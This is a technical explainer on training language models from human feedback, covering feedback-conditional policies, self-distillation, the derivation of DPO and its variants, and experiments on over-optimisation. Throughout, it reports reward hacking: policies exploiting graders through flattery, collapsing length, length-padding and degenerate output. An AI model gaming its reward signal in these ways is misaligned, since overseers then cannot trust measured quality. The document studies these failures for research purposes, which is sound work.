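The offline stage alone brought only a small gain, and most of the improvement came from bootstrapping. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the bootstrapped policy averaged 47.8%, against 47.5% for the best method trained on scores. Its answers also changed with the feedback requested. On the 500 math problems in MATH500, the policy scored 68.5% when the requested comment was fully positive and 17.1% when it was fully negative. When the requested comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the answers contained code.

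The scores GPT-5-nano gave both methods rose sharply at first, but the feedback-conditional policy's scores later lagged behind GRPO's, although the two were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues conclude from this that their policy avoids the reward hacking often seen in methods that train on scores.

GRPO's higher scores at equal accuracy don't show that it hacked the grader, since it trained directly on those scores and would be expected to raise them. The score was also meant to summarise overall quality, and GRPO's solutions may have been clearer or better organised without being correct more often. They may also have contained empty phrases that GPT-5-nano scored highly. Telling these explanations apart would require reading the answers, having an independent grader assess the same qualities, or training for longer to see whether accuracy fell. A lower proxy score at equal accuracy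 is encouraging, but it is also consistent with a policy that was just optimised less for the grader's scores.

The method also relied more on scores and filters than its description suggests. Luo and colleagues discarded problems on which all eight sampled answers were right or all were wrong, then picked one correct and one incorrect answer for comment. They used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as positive. The correctness checks may have helped keep the training data reliable, but feedback on essays or advice wouldn't include such checks. Less polished feedback still worked. In a smaller version of the experiment, comments in the style of ordinary users gave 32.8% average accuracy, compared with 35.3% for comments in the style of professional reviewers.

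#### When the praise was for being concise

One of their own tests looks much more like the flattery example. Some of the positive comments praised answers for being concise. When the pool of requested feedback included these comments, answers grew shorter during bootstrapping and the training loss became unstable. Luo and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which the policy writes shorter answers, the grader gives them positive feedback for brevity, and training on those answers makes the next ones shorter still. They warn that output length can eventually collapse.

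When the researchers removed comments about length from the pool, answers grew steadily longer instead, as they did under GRPO. The comparison measured length and loss, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy fell as answers shrank. But long working tends to help with hard mathematics, and here a reasonable-sounding compliment led the model to shorten it. As in the translation experiment, someone had to notice the problem before it could be fixed.

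### The problem of luck

Raters' preference for flattery is a consistent bias. Feedback conditioning also has a weakness when ratings are partly random, because some answers receive top ratings by luck.

Suppose a plain, useful answer gets 4 out of 5 from every rater, while a joke answer gets 5 from one rater in ten and 1 from the rest. A developer who wants the best answers asks the model for one rated 5. Because the plain answer never received a 5, a perfectly trained model gives the joke answer every time, and its average rating is 1.4.

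Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analyse the general problem. Their setting is the one that Decision Transformer uses, with total reward in place of comments, and they derive the same formula: the old behaviour, reweighted by the probability of the requested outcome. They prove that the method works when outcomes are nearly deterministic and the requested outcome is common enough in the data. If the target is also updated consistently along the way, the achieved return falls short of the requested one by at most

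ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Here ε is the probability that an action turns out differently from usual, α is the share of the training data with the requested return, and H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. For a single step with ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.04 if half the data has the requested return. If only 1% of the data has it, the bound is 1.02, which guarantees nothing. For language models, the rater is part of the environment, and the summarisation project found that human raters are far from deterministic.

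A more sensible target would fix the joke example, since asking for a 4 produces the plain answer, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that this doesn't always work. In one of their examples, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a poor action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each action accounts for half of the successes, so a model conditioned on success picks the poor action half the time. Changing the target wouldn't help, because the only other outcome is failure.

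New rounds of feedback would help in this case. Each round of bootstrapping multiplies the odds of the good action by nine, because lucky ratings don't carry over to the next round. Repetition therefore tends to reduce the effect of random errors in yes-or-no feedback, but it amplifies a shared bias, such as a liking for flattery. Repetition wouldn't help with the joke, which would still be the only answer that ever gets a 5.

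Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example in which a policy chooses between a certain reward of 1 and two gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles also sometimes gives a reward of 1. When conditioned on a reward of 1, the policy chooses that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has trained on. Their fix, ESPER, groups recordings so that the groups reflect the player's choices and carry no information about chance events. It then conditions on each group's average return. ESPER raised the best performance, out of a maximum of 1, from −0.02 to 1.00 on the gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four against a random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048.

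With human feedback, the equivalent would be to condition on the average judgement of several raters. RLHF already does something similar, because a reward model fitted to many noisy comparisons estimates how people usually choose. Quark also avoids this form of luck, since its classifier always gives the same text the same score. Luck has more effect on methods that condition on one person's comment. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the raters share, so the flattering answer in the earlier example would still be rated higher.

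### Teaching the model to anticipate criticism

Several papers from 2026 instead give the model criticism of its own answer and train it to behave as if it had known the criticism from the start. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) calls its version self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO).

In SDPO, the model first writes an answer, for example a program, and receives feedback such as an error message. A second copy of the same model, called the self-teacher, then gets the question and the feedback and works through the original answer token by token. At each position, it gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student, which sees only the question, towards those probabilities by minimising

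Σ_t KL(π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π(·|x, f, y_<t))

where f is the feedback, y_<t is the answer up to token t, and the self-teacher stays fixed during the update. In one example, the model wrote code to list the numbers from 1 to n and then received the comment "Don't include n". The self-teacher disagreed with the original code at only a few tokens, so the correction was much more specific than a low score for the whole program.

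The self-teacher uses feedback very differently from a policy conditioned on praise. A feedback-conditional policy conditioned on a division-by-zero error is expected to write programs that crash with that error. SDPO's prompt presents the error as feedback on a failed attempt and includes an instruction to solve the problem correctly, so the self-teacher tries to avoid the crash. SDPO doesn't require the developer to request praise or the model to learn what usually earns it.

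With Qwen3-8B, SDPO reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. To make training more stable, Hübotter and colleagues had to make the self-teacher change more slowly than the student and use a symmetric measure of the distance between them. They also show that the loss amounts to a policy gradient, in which the reward for each token depends on how much more probable the feedback makes it. SDPO, like training on filtered samples, is therefore close to reinforcement learning.

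These accuracy gains come from tasks with reliable feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) states that such methods assume the model that sees the feedback performs at least as well, on average, as the one that doesn't. This assumption usually holds when the feedback is an error message from a working program, but it may fail when a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is mistaken. If the self-teacher adopts the user's wrong answer, the student learns to give that answer even when nobody has complained.

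The self-teacher can also pass on preferences that the feedback doesn't justify. Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, find that the standard method does this while leaving much of the feedback's actual guidance unused. They address this by comparing the teacher's predictions before and after it sees the feedback, which helps isolate what the feedback contributed.

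The form of the feedback also matters. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compares criticism that follows the model's reasoning step by step with a complete reference solution. Accuracy with the step-by-step criticism was 5.27 points higher than with the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than with GRPO. The criticism changed the model's behaviour mainly where the reasoning had failed, whereas the reference solution pushed the model to change every token, including those in correct steps that the reference worded differently.

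## How does direct preference optimisation replace the reward model?

A feedback-conditional policy that conditions perfectly on praise also solves a KL-constrained reward problem. A similar result holds for any reward, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, uses it in reverse. RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the best policy, whereas DPO starts with a policy, works out which reward it would be best for, and adjusts the policy until this reward predicts the labellers' choices.

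Developers adopted the idea quickly. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) already described training directly on preference pairs as increasingly common, and cited progress in open models as evidence.

### Deriving the loss

The first step is to find the best RLHF policy for a given reward. One candidate reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

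π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The rearrangement that worked for the feedback-conditional policy works here too. With r(x, y)/β in place of log p(praise|x, y), and both sides multiplied by β, it gives

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

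The left side is the RLHF objective. As before, it is largest when the last KL divergence is zero, which happens at π = π*, so the candidate is the optimum.

The weight β strongly affects this optimum. With β = 1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by e, about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the same lead multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000.

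Nobody can compute π* directly, because Z(x) covers every answer the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^225 possible summaries of 48 tokens. PPO gets around this by moving the policy towards π* in small steps. DPO gets around it by taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β·log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x)

The last term is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

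r(x, B) − r(x, A) = β·log[π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)] − β·log[π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)]

Finally, DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and fits it to the labels by maximum likelihood:

m = β·log[π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β·log[π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)]

loss = −log σ(m)

Direct preference optimisation uses the reward model's loss from the RLHF pipeline, but replaces the network's score with β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. This quantity, called the implicit reward, is positive for answers that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. The margin m is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's.

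Writing the reward this way doesn't limit which preferences it can express. Any reward can be put in this form by adding a constant that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the comparisons between responses nor the best policy.

### One training step

The gradient of the loss is

∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(chosen|x) − ∇log π(rejected|x)]

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient of the loss, which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected answer is preferred. A pair's weight is therefore close to β when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected answer, and close to zero when it is much higher for the chosen one. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a version without this weighting can make the language model degenerate.

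Suppose a tiny model can write only three summaries of the beach post. It initially gives summary A a probability of 60%, summary B 10%, and an unrated summary C 30%. The labeller prefers B to A. The policy and the reference policy are still identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693. With β = 0.1, the weight on the pair is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

The model stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each summary. It computes each summary's probability by exponentiating its logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The bracketed term in the gradient is +1 for B's logit, −1 for A's and 0 for C's. With a learning rate of 20, chosen to make the effect visible in one step, the update adds 1 to B's logit and subtracts 1 from A's.

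| Summary | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | 60% | 28% | −0.077 |
| B (chosen) | 10% | 34% | +0.123 |
| C (unrated) | 30% | 38% | +0.023 |

The margin is now 0.2, the loss has dropped to 0.598, and the weight on the pair has dropped from 0.05 to 0.045. Summary C has also become more probable, although nobody rated it.

How far the margin should grow depends on how strongly people agree. If 73% of labellers prefer B, the average loss is lowest at a margin of about 1, because σ(1) ≈ 0.73. But if the dataset has only one label for this pair, the loss doesn't reflect the 27% of people who would disagree. It then has no minimum, and a flexible enough policy can keep lowering it indefinitely by widening the margin.

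### Changing the outer function

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues argued that when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, DPO overfits the labels and in effect ignores the KL penalty. To address this, they proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the margin a fixed target.

Tang and colleagues show that DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) all minimise the average of f(m) over the preference pairs and differ only in the function f. Each f is a standard loss for training a classifier, in this case one that distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one.

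| Method | f(m) | Loss at m = 0 | Loss at m = 1 | Loss at m = 3 | Effect once m passes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.049 | Keeps widening the margin, more and more weakly |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 | Pulls the margin back to 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Leaves the margin alone |

IPO's target is relative to the reference policy. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 means raising the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by 10 nats. If the reference policy favoured the rejected answer by 12 nats, a perfect fit would still leave the rejected answer ahead by 2 nats, making it about seven times as probable as the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the general result that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still be more likely to write the answers people rejected.

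The original SLiC loss for human feedback was somewhat different. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied the hinge directly to log-probabilities, without dividing by the reference policy, and added ordinary supervised training on a target summary y_target to stop the model from drifting:

max(0, δ − log π(chosen|x) + log π(rejected|x)) − λ·log π(y_target|x)

The SLiC paper trained a 770-million-parameter model on the Reddit comparisons released by Stiennon and colleagues, and used an 11-billion-parameter ranking model to compare its summaries with human-written ones. The purely supervised model won 45.0% of these comparisons. Further fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone raised this to 51.7%, and SLiC raised it to 82.9%. Making the rejected summaries less likely therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the ranking model had learned from the same human labels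 and may have shared their biases.

It was also hard to tell when to stop training the direct version of SLiC. Its loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer and never settled at a stable length. Zhao and colleagues had removed the separate scorer from the loss, but they still needed the ranking model to pick the best checkpoint, whose summaries averaged 41 words, compared with 27 for the human ones.

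Training converged reliably in another version, where the ranking model first sorted the policy's own samples into chosen and rejected summaries. Human raters preferred this version's summaries to those of the 6-billion-parameter PPO model from the original summarisation project by 66% to 34%. However, this version's summaries were slightly longer, and most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for length.

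Tang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of f matters less than the choice of β. All the losses reached similar peak quality at a similar distance from the reference policy, and quality later fell with each of them. DPO generally needed a larger β than IPO to keep the policy equally close to the reference.

### Single ratings and no reference policy

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) works with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, so developers don't have to collect comparisons. It is named after the psychologists behind prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO compares an answer's log-ratio, log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], with a reference point z, the policy's average KL divergence from the reference policy. The value of the answer is λ·σ(β·(log-ratio − z)) for a thumbs-up and λ·σ(β·(z − log-ratio))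 for a thumbs-down. The loss is λ minus this value. The weight λ can differ between the two labels, which helps when one is much more common. With λ = 1, β = 0.1, z = 2 and a log-ratio of 12, a thumbs-up gives a loss of 0.27 and a thumbs-down 0.73. The loss curve flattens at both ends, so an answer whose label strongly contradicts the policy has little influence, whereas DPO gives such examples the most weight. This could limit the damage from wrong labels, but it could also stop correct labels from fixing the policy's worst errors. *KTO* (2024) reports results as good as or better than those of preference-based methods, but concludes that no single loss is best in every setting.

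Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) keeps the preference pairs and drops the reference policy. Its reward is the answer's average log-probability per token, multiplied by β:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens. The loss is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − γ), so the chosen answer has to lead by a margin γ before the loss becomes small. Suppose a 40-token summary has a log-probability of −60 and a 30-token one has −48. The shorter summary is more probable overall, but SimPO ranks the longer one higher because it averages −1.5 per token against −1.6. One motive for this design was the mismatch that also affects IPO. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains, DPO can give the chosen answer a higher implicit reward while the model remains more likely to generate the rejected one, and SimPO brings the two rankings into line. *SimPO* (2024)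 reports consistently better results than earlier methods without exploiting length. Leaving out the reference policy also saves memory, though the paper concedes that DPO could save as much by running the reference policy separately from the training step. The cost is that the loss no longer contains any term tying the policy to its starting point, and the derivation from the RLHF objective no longer applies.

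### What DPO removes and what it keeps

PPO usually needs four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a network that estimates expected reward. It also has to generate new answers throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy, and it trains on existing answers. It therefore takes less compute and is easier to run. It also rules out one familiar form of reward hacking, in which the policy generates new answers, a reward model scores them, and training reinforces the answers it overrates.

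According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF relies on two approximations. The first is that a score for each answer can stand in for comparisons between answers. The second is that a reward model trained on collected answers will generalise to the different answers the policy later writes. They say DPO avoids the second but still depends on the first.

DPO avoids using a reward model to score unfamiliar answers, but the trained policy still has to give every possible answer some probability, including answers that no labeller saw. A few thousand comparisons can't determine all of those probabilities, so the policy has to generalise in place of the reward model, and its generalisation is harder to inspect.

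The proxy also remains, because the implicit reward is learned from the same finite set of labels, with the same loss, as an ordinary reward model. If labellers favour long or flattering answers, DPO can lower its loss by making such answers more probable.

### When DPO and RLHF give the same policy

Tang and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the best RLHF policy for the reward function that minimises the reward-model loss. They prove the same for every f in the family. The result assumes that both methods are optimised perfectly, and real training can fall short of this in several ways.

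The derivation requires full support, meaning that the reference policy gives every answer a probability above zero. Otherwise the ratio π/π_ref is undefined. Language models normally satisfy this condition, at least in theory, because they give every token a positive probability. It is much harder to collect preference data that covers every answer. In the three-summary example, no comparison involves summary C, so many reward functions fit the label equally well. Each has its own best policy, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will find.

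Training also has to reach the lowest possible loss, with a policy flexible enough to represent the solution. In practice, developers stop before the minimum, and up to that point DPO restrains the policy differently from RLHF. Tang and colleagues analyse this difference for small departures from the reference policy. Let ρ be the margin divided by β. Every smooth loss in the family then roughly favours increasing ρ while penalising ρ². This penalty covers only answers in the dataset, while RLHF's KL penalty acts in a similar way on answers that the policy currently writes. When they trained summarisation models, the two measures of drift moved together with a large β, but less closely with a small one. Even with a large β, small changes in the dataset penalty could accompany much larger changes in the KL divergence.

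DPO also relies on the preference model being right. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that DPO inherits RLHF's assumptions that each answer has a single underlying score and that the Bradley-Terry formula turns score differences into choice probabilities. If most labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, so both methods fit the wrong model. The two methods can also fit it differently when data is limited, because RLHF's reward model and DPO's policy make different errors. Liu, Shi and Sun suggest that a separate reward model may be better when labels are scarce or the preference model is likely to be wrong.

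### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, researchers can plot the reward model's score against a gold score and see where the two part. DPO has no separate score to plot. The implicit reward seems an obvious substitute. Averaged over the policy's own answers, however, it is

E[β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] = β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π

A policy's average implicit reward on its own answers is its KL divergence from the reference policy, multiplied by β. With β = 0.1, a policy that has drifted 20 nats from the reference has an average implicit reward of 2, whether its answers have become excellent or useless.

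A direct preference method can instead be called over-optimising when its loss on the preference pairs keeps falling, or its margin keeps growing, while the true quality of its answers gets worse. Researchers can also compare policies trained for different lengths of time or with different values of β, and plot true quality against KL divergence. If quality rises and then falls as the divergence grows, the pattern matches what Gao and colleagues found for RLHF and best-of-n. In both cases, researchers must judge new answers from the policy.

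Testing on held-out preference pairs would reveal ordinary overfitting, where the policy predicts preferences well on the training pairs but poorly on the rest, but it isn't enough to rule out reward hacking. Held-out pairs usually contain the same kinds of answers as the training pairs, with labels from the same people. A policy could rank them well and still write bad answers of a kind that appears in neither set, or reproduce a fault that the labellers rewarded in both.

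## Do direct preference methods still over-optimise?

Most experiments that have looked for over-optimisation in direct preference methods have found it. When researchers train a policy with DPO or a similar loss and judge its new answers during training, quality usually rises, peaks and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed test. Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn co-wrote both this paper and the original DPO paper, so they had little reason to exaggerate DPO's faults.

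### Sixty-three training runs

Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They then trained each model on about 92,000 preference pairs from the Reddit summarisation project, using three losses (DPO, IPO and the hinge-loss form of SLiC) and seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations of model size, loss and β. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of 128 pairs, or about 720 updates.

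To measure quality, the researchers had each model summarise 256 posts it had not trained on. GPT-4 Turbo then chose between the model's summary and the one in the dataset. The researchers randomised the order of the two summaries because language model judges can favour an answer based on its position. They repeated the test at four points during the epoch and measured the KL divergence from the reference policy each time.

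With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so any single measurement is rough. The evidence comes from the pattern across many runs.

### The best model often came early

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under loose constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of the epoch, after at most 23,000 pairs or about 180 updates. This was soon after the learning rate reached its full value, which took 150 updates. Finishing the epoch took four times as much compute as stopping there, moved the models further from the reference policy and made their summaries worse.

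Model size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest for a given β, had the lowest win rates and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model did better, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation.

IPO also ended with a lower KL divergence than the other losses at the same β, as its designers intended. So it is hard to tell from these runs whether IPO produces better quality at a given KL divergence or simply keeps the divergence lower. The experiments of Tang and colleagues, in which all the losses peaked at a similar quality and KL divergence, suggest that it simply keeps the divergence lower.

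### What the shape of the curve can tell us

Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to their own results, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The curve is a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. It fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself.

A quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted the DPO results about as well as the reinforcement learning curve did. The data therefore don't establish that DPO over-optimises in the same way as reinforcement learning.

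The fits do support a fast rise in quality followed by a slower fall. Suppose quality peaks at a KL divergence of 25 nats, where d, the square root of the divergence, is 5. A quadratic in the KL divergence would return to its starting level at 50 nats, because the curve is symmetrical about its peak. A quadratic in d would return to it at d = 10, or 100 nats. The measured win rates looked more like the quadratic in d.

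### Loss and accuracy are poor guides to quality

A developer who wants to stop at the peak would struggle to recognise it from the two obvious statistics, the training loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward. This accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between it and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO they found a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss predicted the win rate no better.

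*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) shows DPO training curves on which a higher evaluation loss went with a better win rate, so stopping at the lowest loss would have picked a worse checkpoint. The paper concludes that early stopping is not an option because nobody can monitor the win rate during training. That seems too strong, since developers can save checkpoints, generate answers from each and have a judge compare them, as Rafailov and colleagues did. But this brings back a separate grader, which DPO was supposed to make unnecessary, and any fault in the grader can affect which checkpoint is chosen.

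The probability of the chosen answers doesn't show where the peak is either. It often falls during DPO training, and Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates improved as it fell, up to a certain point, and then got worse. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) similarly reports that, for models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, making the better answers more probable did not consistently improve performance. A quadratic curve described the relationship between probability and performance with about a quarter less error than a straight line.

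### Could something else explain the decline?

#### A judge with different tastes

People labelled the preference pairs, but GPT-4 judged the results. If GPT-4's criteria for a good summary differ from the labellers', a policy could keep improving by the labellers' standards while losing more of GPT-4's comparisons. Some of the measured decline might then reflect that difference rather than over-optimisation.

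In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) removed this possibility by using a single gold reward model both to label the preference pairs and to judge the trained policies. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries for two epochs, with three random seeds. With β = 0.01, DPO and most of the modified versions they tested peaked after 30–40% of the data, then declined as the KL divergence grew. They were promoting their own modification, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses in the others. Still, the early peak closely matches the earlier result, despite the different model family and judge.

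A gold model isn't a person, though, and neither is GPT-4. Human judgements at each stage of training would be better evidence than either.

#### Ordinary overfitting

Models can also get worse by memorising their training examples. This is most likely when they see the same examples many times, but the Pythia runs used each pair only once. Overfitting would also normally raise the loss on held-out pairs, yet the loss barely tracked the decline in quality.

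Simple memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, but it may contribute. Several pairs can share the same post, and 92,000 comparisons cover only a small fraction of the summaries a model could write. Rafailov and colleagues describe the problem partly as overfitting. They varied the model, the loss and β but kept the dataset the same size, so their results don't show how much of the decline more data would prevent.

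Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, suggest that extra data helps only slowly. In their simplified model, each answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. A policy that learns from M comparisons and moves K nats from its starting point can improve average quality by at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

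where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit applies however the policy uses the comparisons, so within this model it covers DPO as well as RLHF. Even if every answer is relevant to every prompt, so that p = 1, the logarithm for 92,000 comparisons is about 12. Moving further than 12 nats then can't raise the limit. Ten times as much data raises this threshold only to about 14 nats.

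These numbers shouldn't be read as predictions for real models. The independence assumption means a label on one answer gives no information about a similar one, but language models generalise between answers. The formula also accounts for why gains run out but not for why quality falls. Aouad and colleagues found that the formula fitted the gains well in experiments with explicit reward models and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, but those experiments didn't include DPO.

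#### One model family and one task

Rafailov and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, using DPO and SLiC with several values of β. They again saw the win rate rise and then fall as KL divergence increased, so the problem is not limited to Pythia or Reddit summaries. But like the first test, this one used a small model and GPT-4 as the judge, so those limitations remain. It left out IPO, so we can't tell from it whether IPO's advantage carries over to conversations.

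#### Do larger models escape?

Over-optimisation lessened from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, but Rafailov and colleagues lacked the resources to test whether it would disappear in larger models. Later projects that used DPO at larger scales still had problems.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes DPO training with up to 260,000 preference pairs for models of 7 billion parameters and 200,000 for one of 32 billion. The developers found that performance improved up to a point that depended on the task, then got worse with further tuning, so they tried different learning rates and dataset sizes. They kept β fixed at 5, but their version of DPO divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer, so the effective β is much smaller, at 0.05 for an answer of 100 tokens. Their results show that too much preference training can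 hurt performance, but because they didn't vary β, the results don't link the harm to KL divergence as directly as the Pythia experiments do.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a study of how people's preferences differ, reports a more dramatic failure. The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.3-70B towards several sets of values. In one run, with β = 0.05, the model ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself. Raising β to 0.2 fixed this. A β of 0.05 worked for the other runs, so a value that is safe for one set of preferences may be too small for another, even with the same model. The failure was a collapse rather than a gradual decline, and the researchers didn't trace how quality changed before it.

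Larger models may well tolerate more optimisation, but these cases give no reason to think that scale alone solves the problem.

### How does the damage compare with reinforcement learning?

Direct preference methods could still be an improvement if they over-optimise less than reinforcement learning does. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the training pairs and later scored each policy's summaries against human-written ones.

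They compared DPO with Dr.GRPO, a variant of the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO that omits one scaling step, and with their own method, SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO adds a safeguard for answers that the reward model may have put on the wrong side of their group's average score. For each answer, it calculates Δ, the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move the answer to the other side. It then multiplies the answer's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold. An answer with Δ = 2ε counts half as much as usual. If Δ = ε/2, the multiplier is −1, and training pushes the answer's probability in the opposite direction.

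Before any preference training, the fine-tuned model won 15.7% of comparisons. The last column below shows the share of the best checkpoint's gain over that baseline that the model had lost by the end of training.

| Training | Best win rate | Final win rate | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.3% | 49.2% | 8% |
| Dr.GRPO | 55.8% | 21.0% | 87% |
| SignCert-PO | 62.1% | 60.0% | 5% |

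Reinforcement learning without the safeguard lost nearly all its gains. In one post, a 17-year-old didn't know how to turn down a girl after leading her to think he wanted to date her. The final Dr.GRPO model summarised it as a string of fragments separated by slashes, beginning "talks/ possible dates/ feelings for girl". DPO did not collapse as badly, but its best checkpoint was slightly worse than the best from Dr.GRPO, and reinforcement learning with the safeguard beat both.

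DPO's decline of 3.1 points is small enough to be partly noise. Ono and colleagues mention 512 evaluation prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 2.2 points. Picking the best of several noisy checkpoints also tends to exaggerate the peak. They tried several values of β for DPO and reported the best one. This is a fair way to show what DPO can do, but it tends to hide over-optimisation, because they would not have chosen a value that led to a large decline. However, they also tuned Dr.GRPO's KL penalty, and Dr.GRPO still collapsed.

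This table is weak evidence for a general claim. It covers one small model, the researchers were testing a rival to DPO, and they give no spread across random seeds for the DPO result. They checked with other judges that SignCert-PO still beat Dr.GRPO, but reported no such check for DPO.

Whether reinforcement learning collapsed also depended heavily on the setting. Dr.GRPO finished at 63.3% with the same 1-billion-parameter policy when the reward model was trained on about five times as many preference pairs. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy finished at 63.6% and a 6.9-billion-parameter one at 87.3%, though with a different judge. On AlpacaFarm's general instructions, Dr.GRPO left models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters worse than before reinforcement learning. Ono and colleagues didn't report DPO results in any of these settings, so DPO's advantage in avoiding collapse might grow, shrink or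 reverse there.

An earlier comparison pointed the other way. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that online methods, which sample new answers during training, and offline methods, which train on a fixed dataset, both over-optimised, but that the offline methods deteriorated more.

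## Why can a loss on fixed data favour answers that nobody rated?

A direct preference method trains only on answers that somebody has rated, yet the trained policy often moves probability to answers outside the data, some of which are bad. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers in each pair. It doesn't directly reward or penalise other answers, so their probabilities depend on how the network generalises.

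### The same loss from very different policies

Suppose β = 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of a chosen answer by 5 nats and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5. The margin is 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, and the DPO loss is 0.313. Now suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 2 nats and that of the rejected answer falls by 12. The margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 12) = 1, so the loss is again 0.313. The first policy produces the chosen answer about 150 times as often as before training, and the second produces it about a seventh as often.

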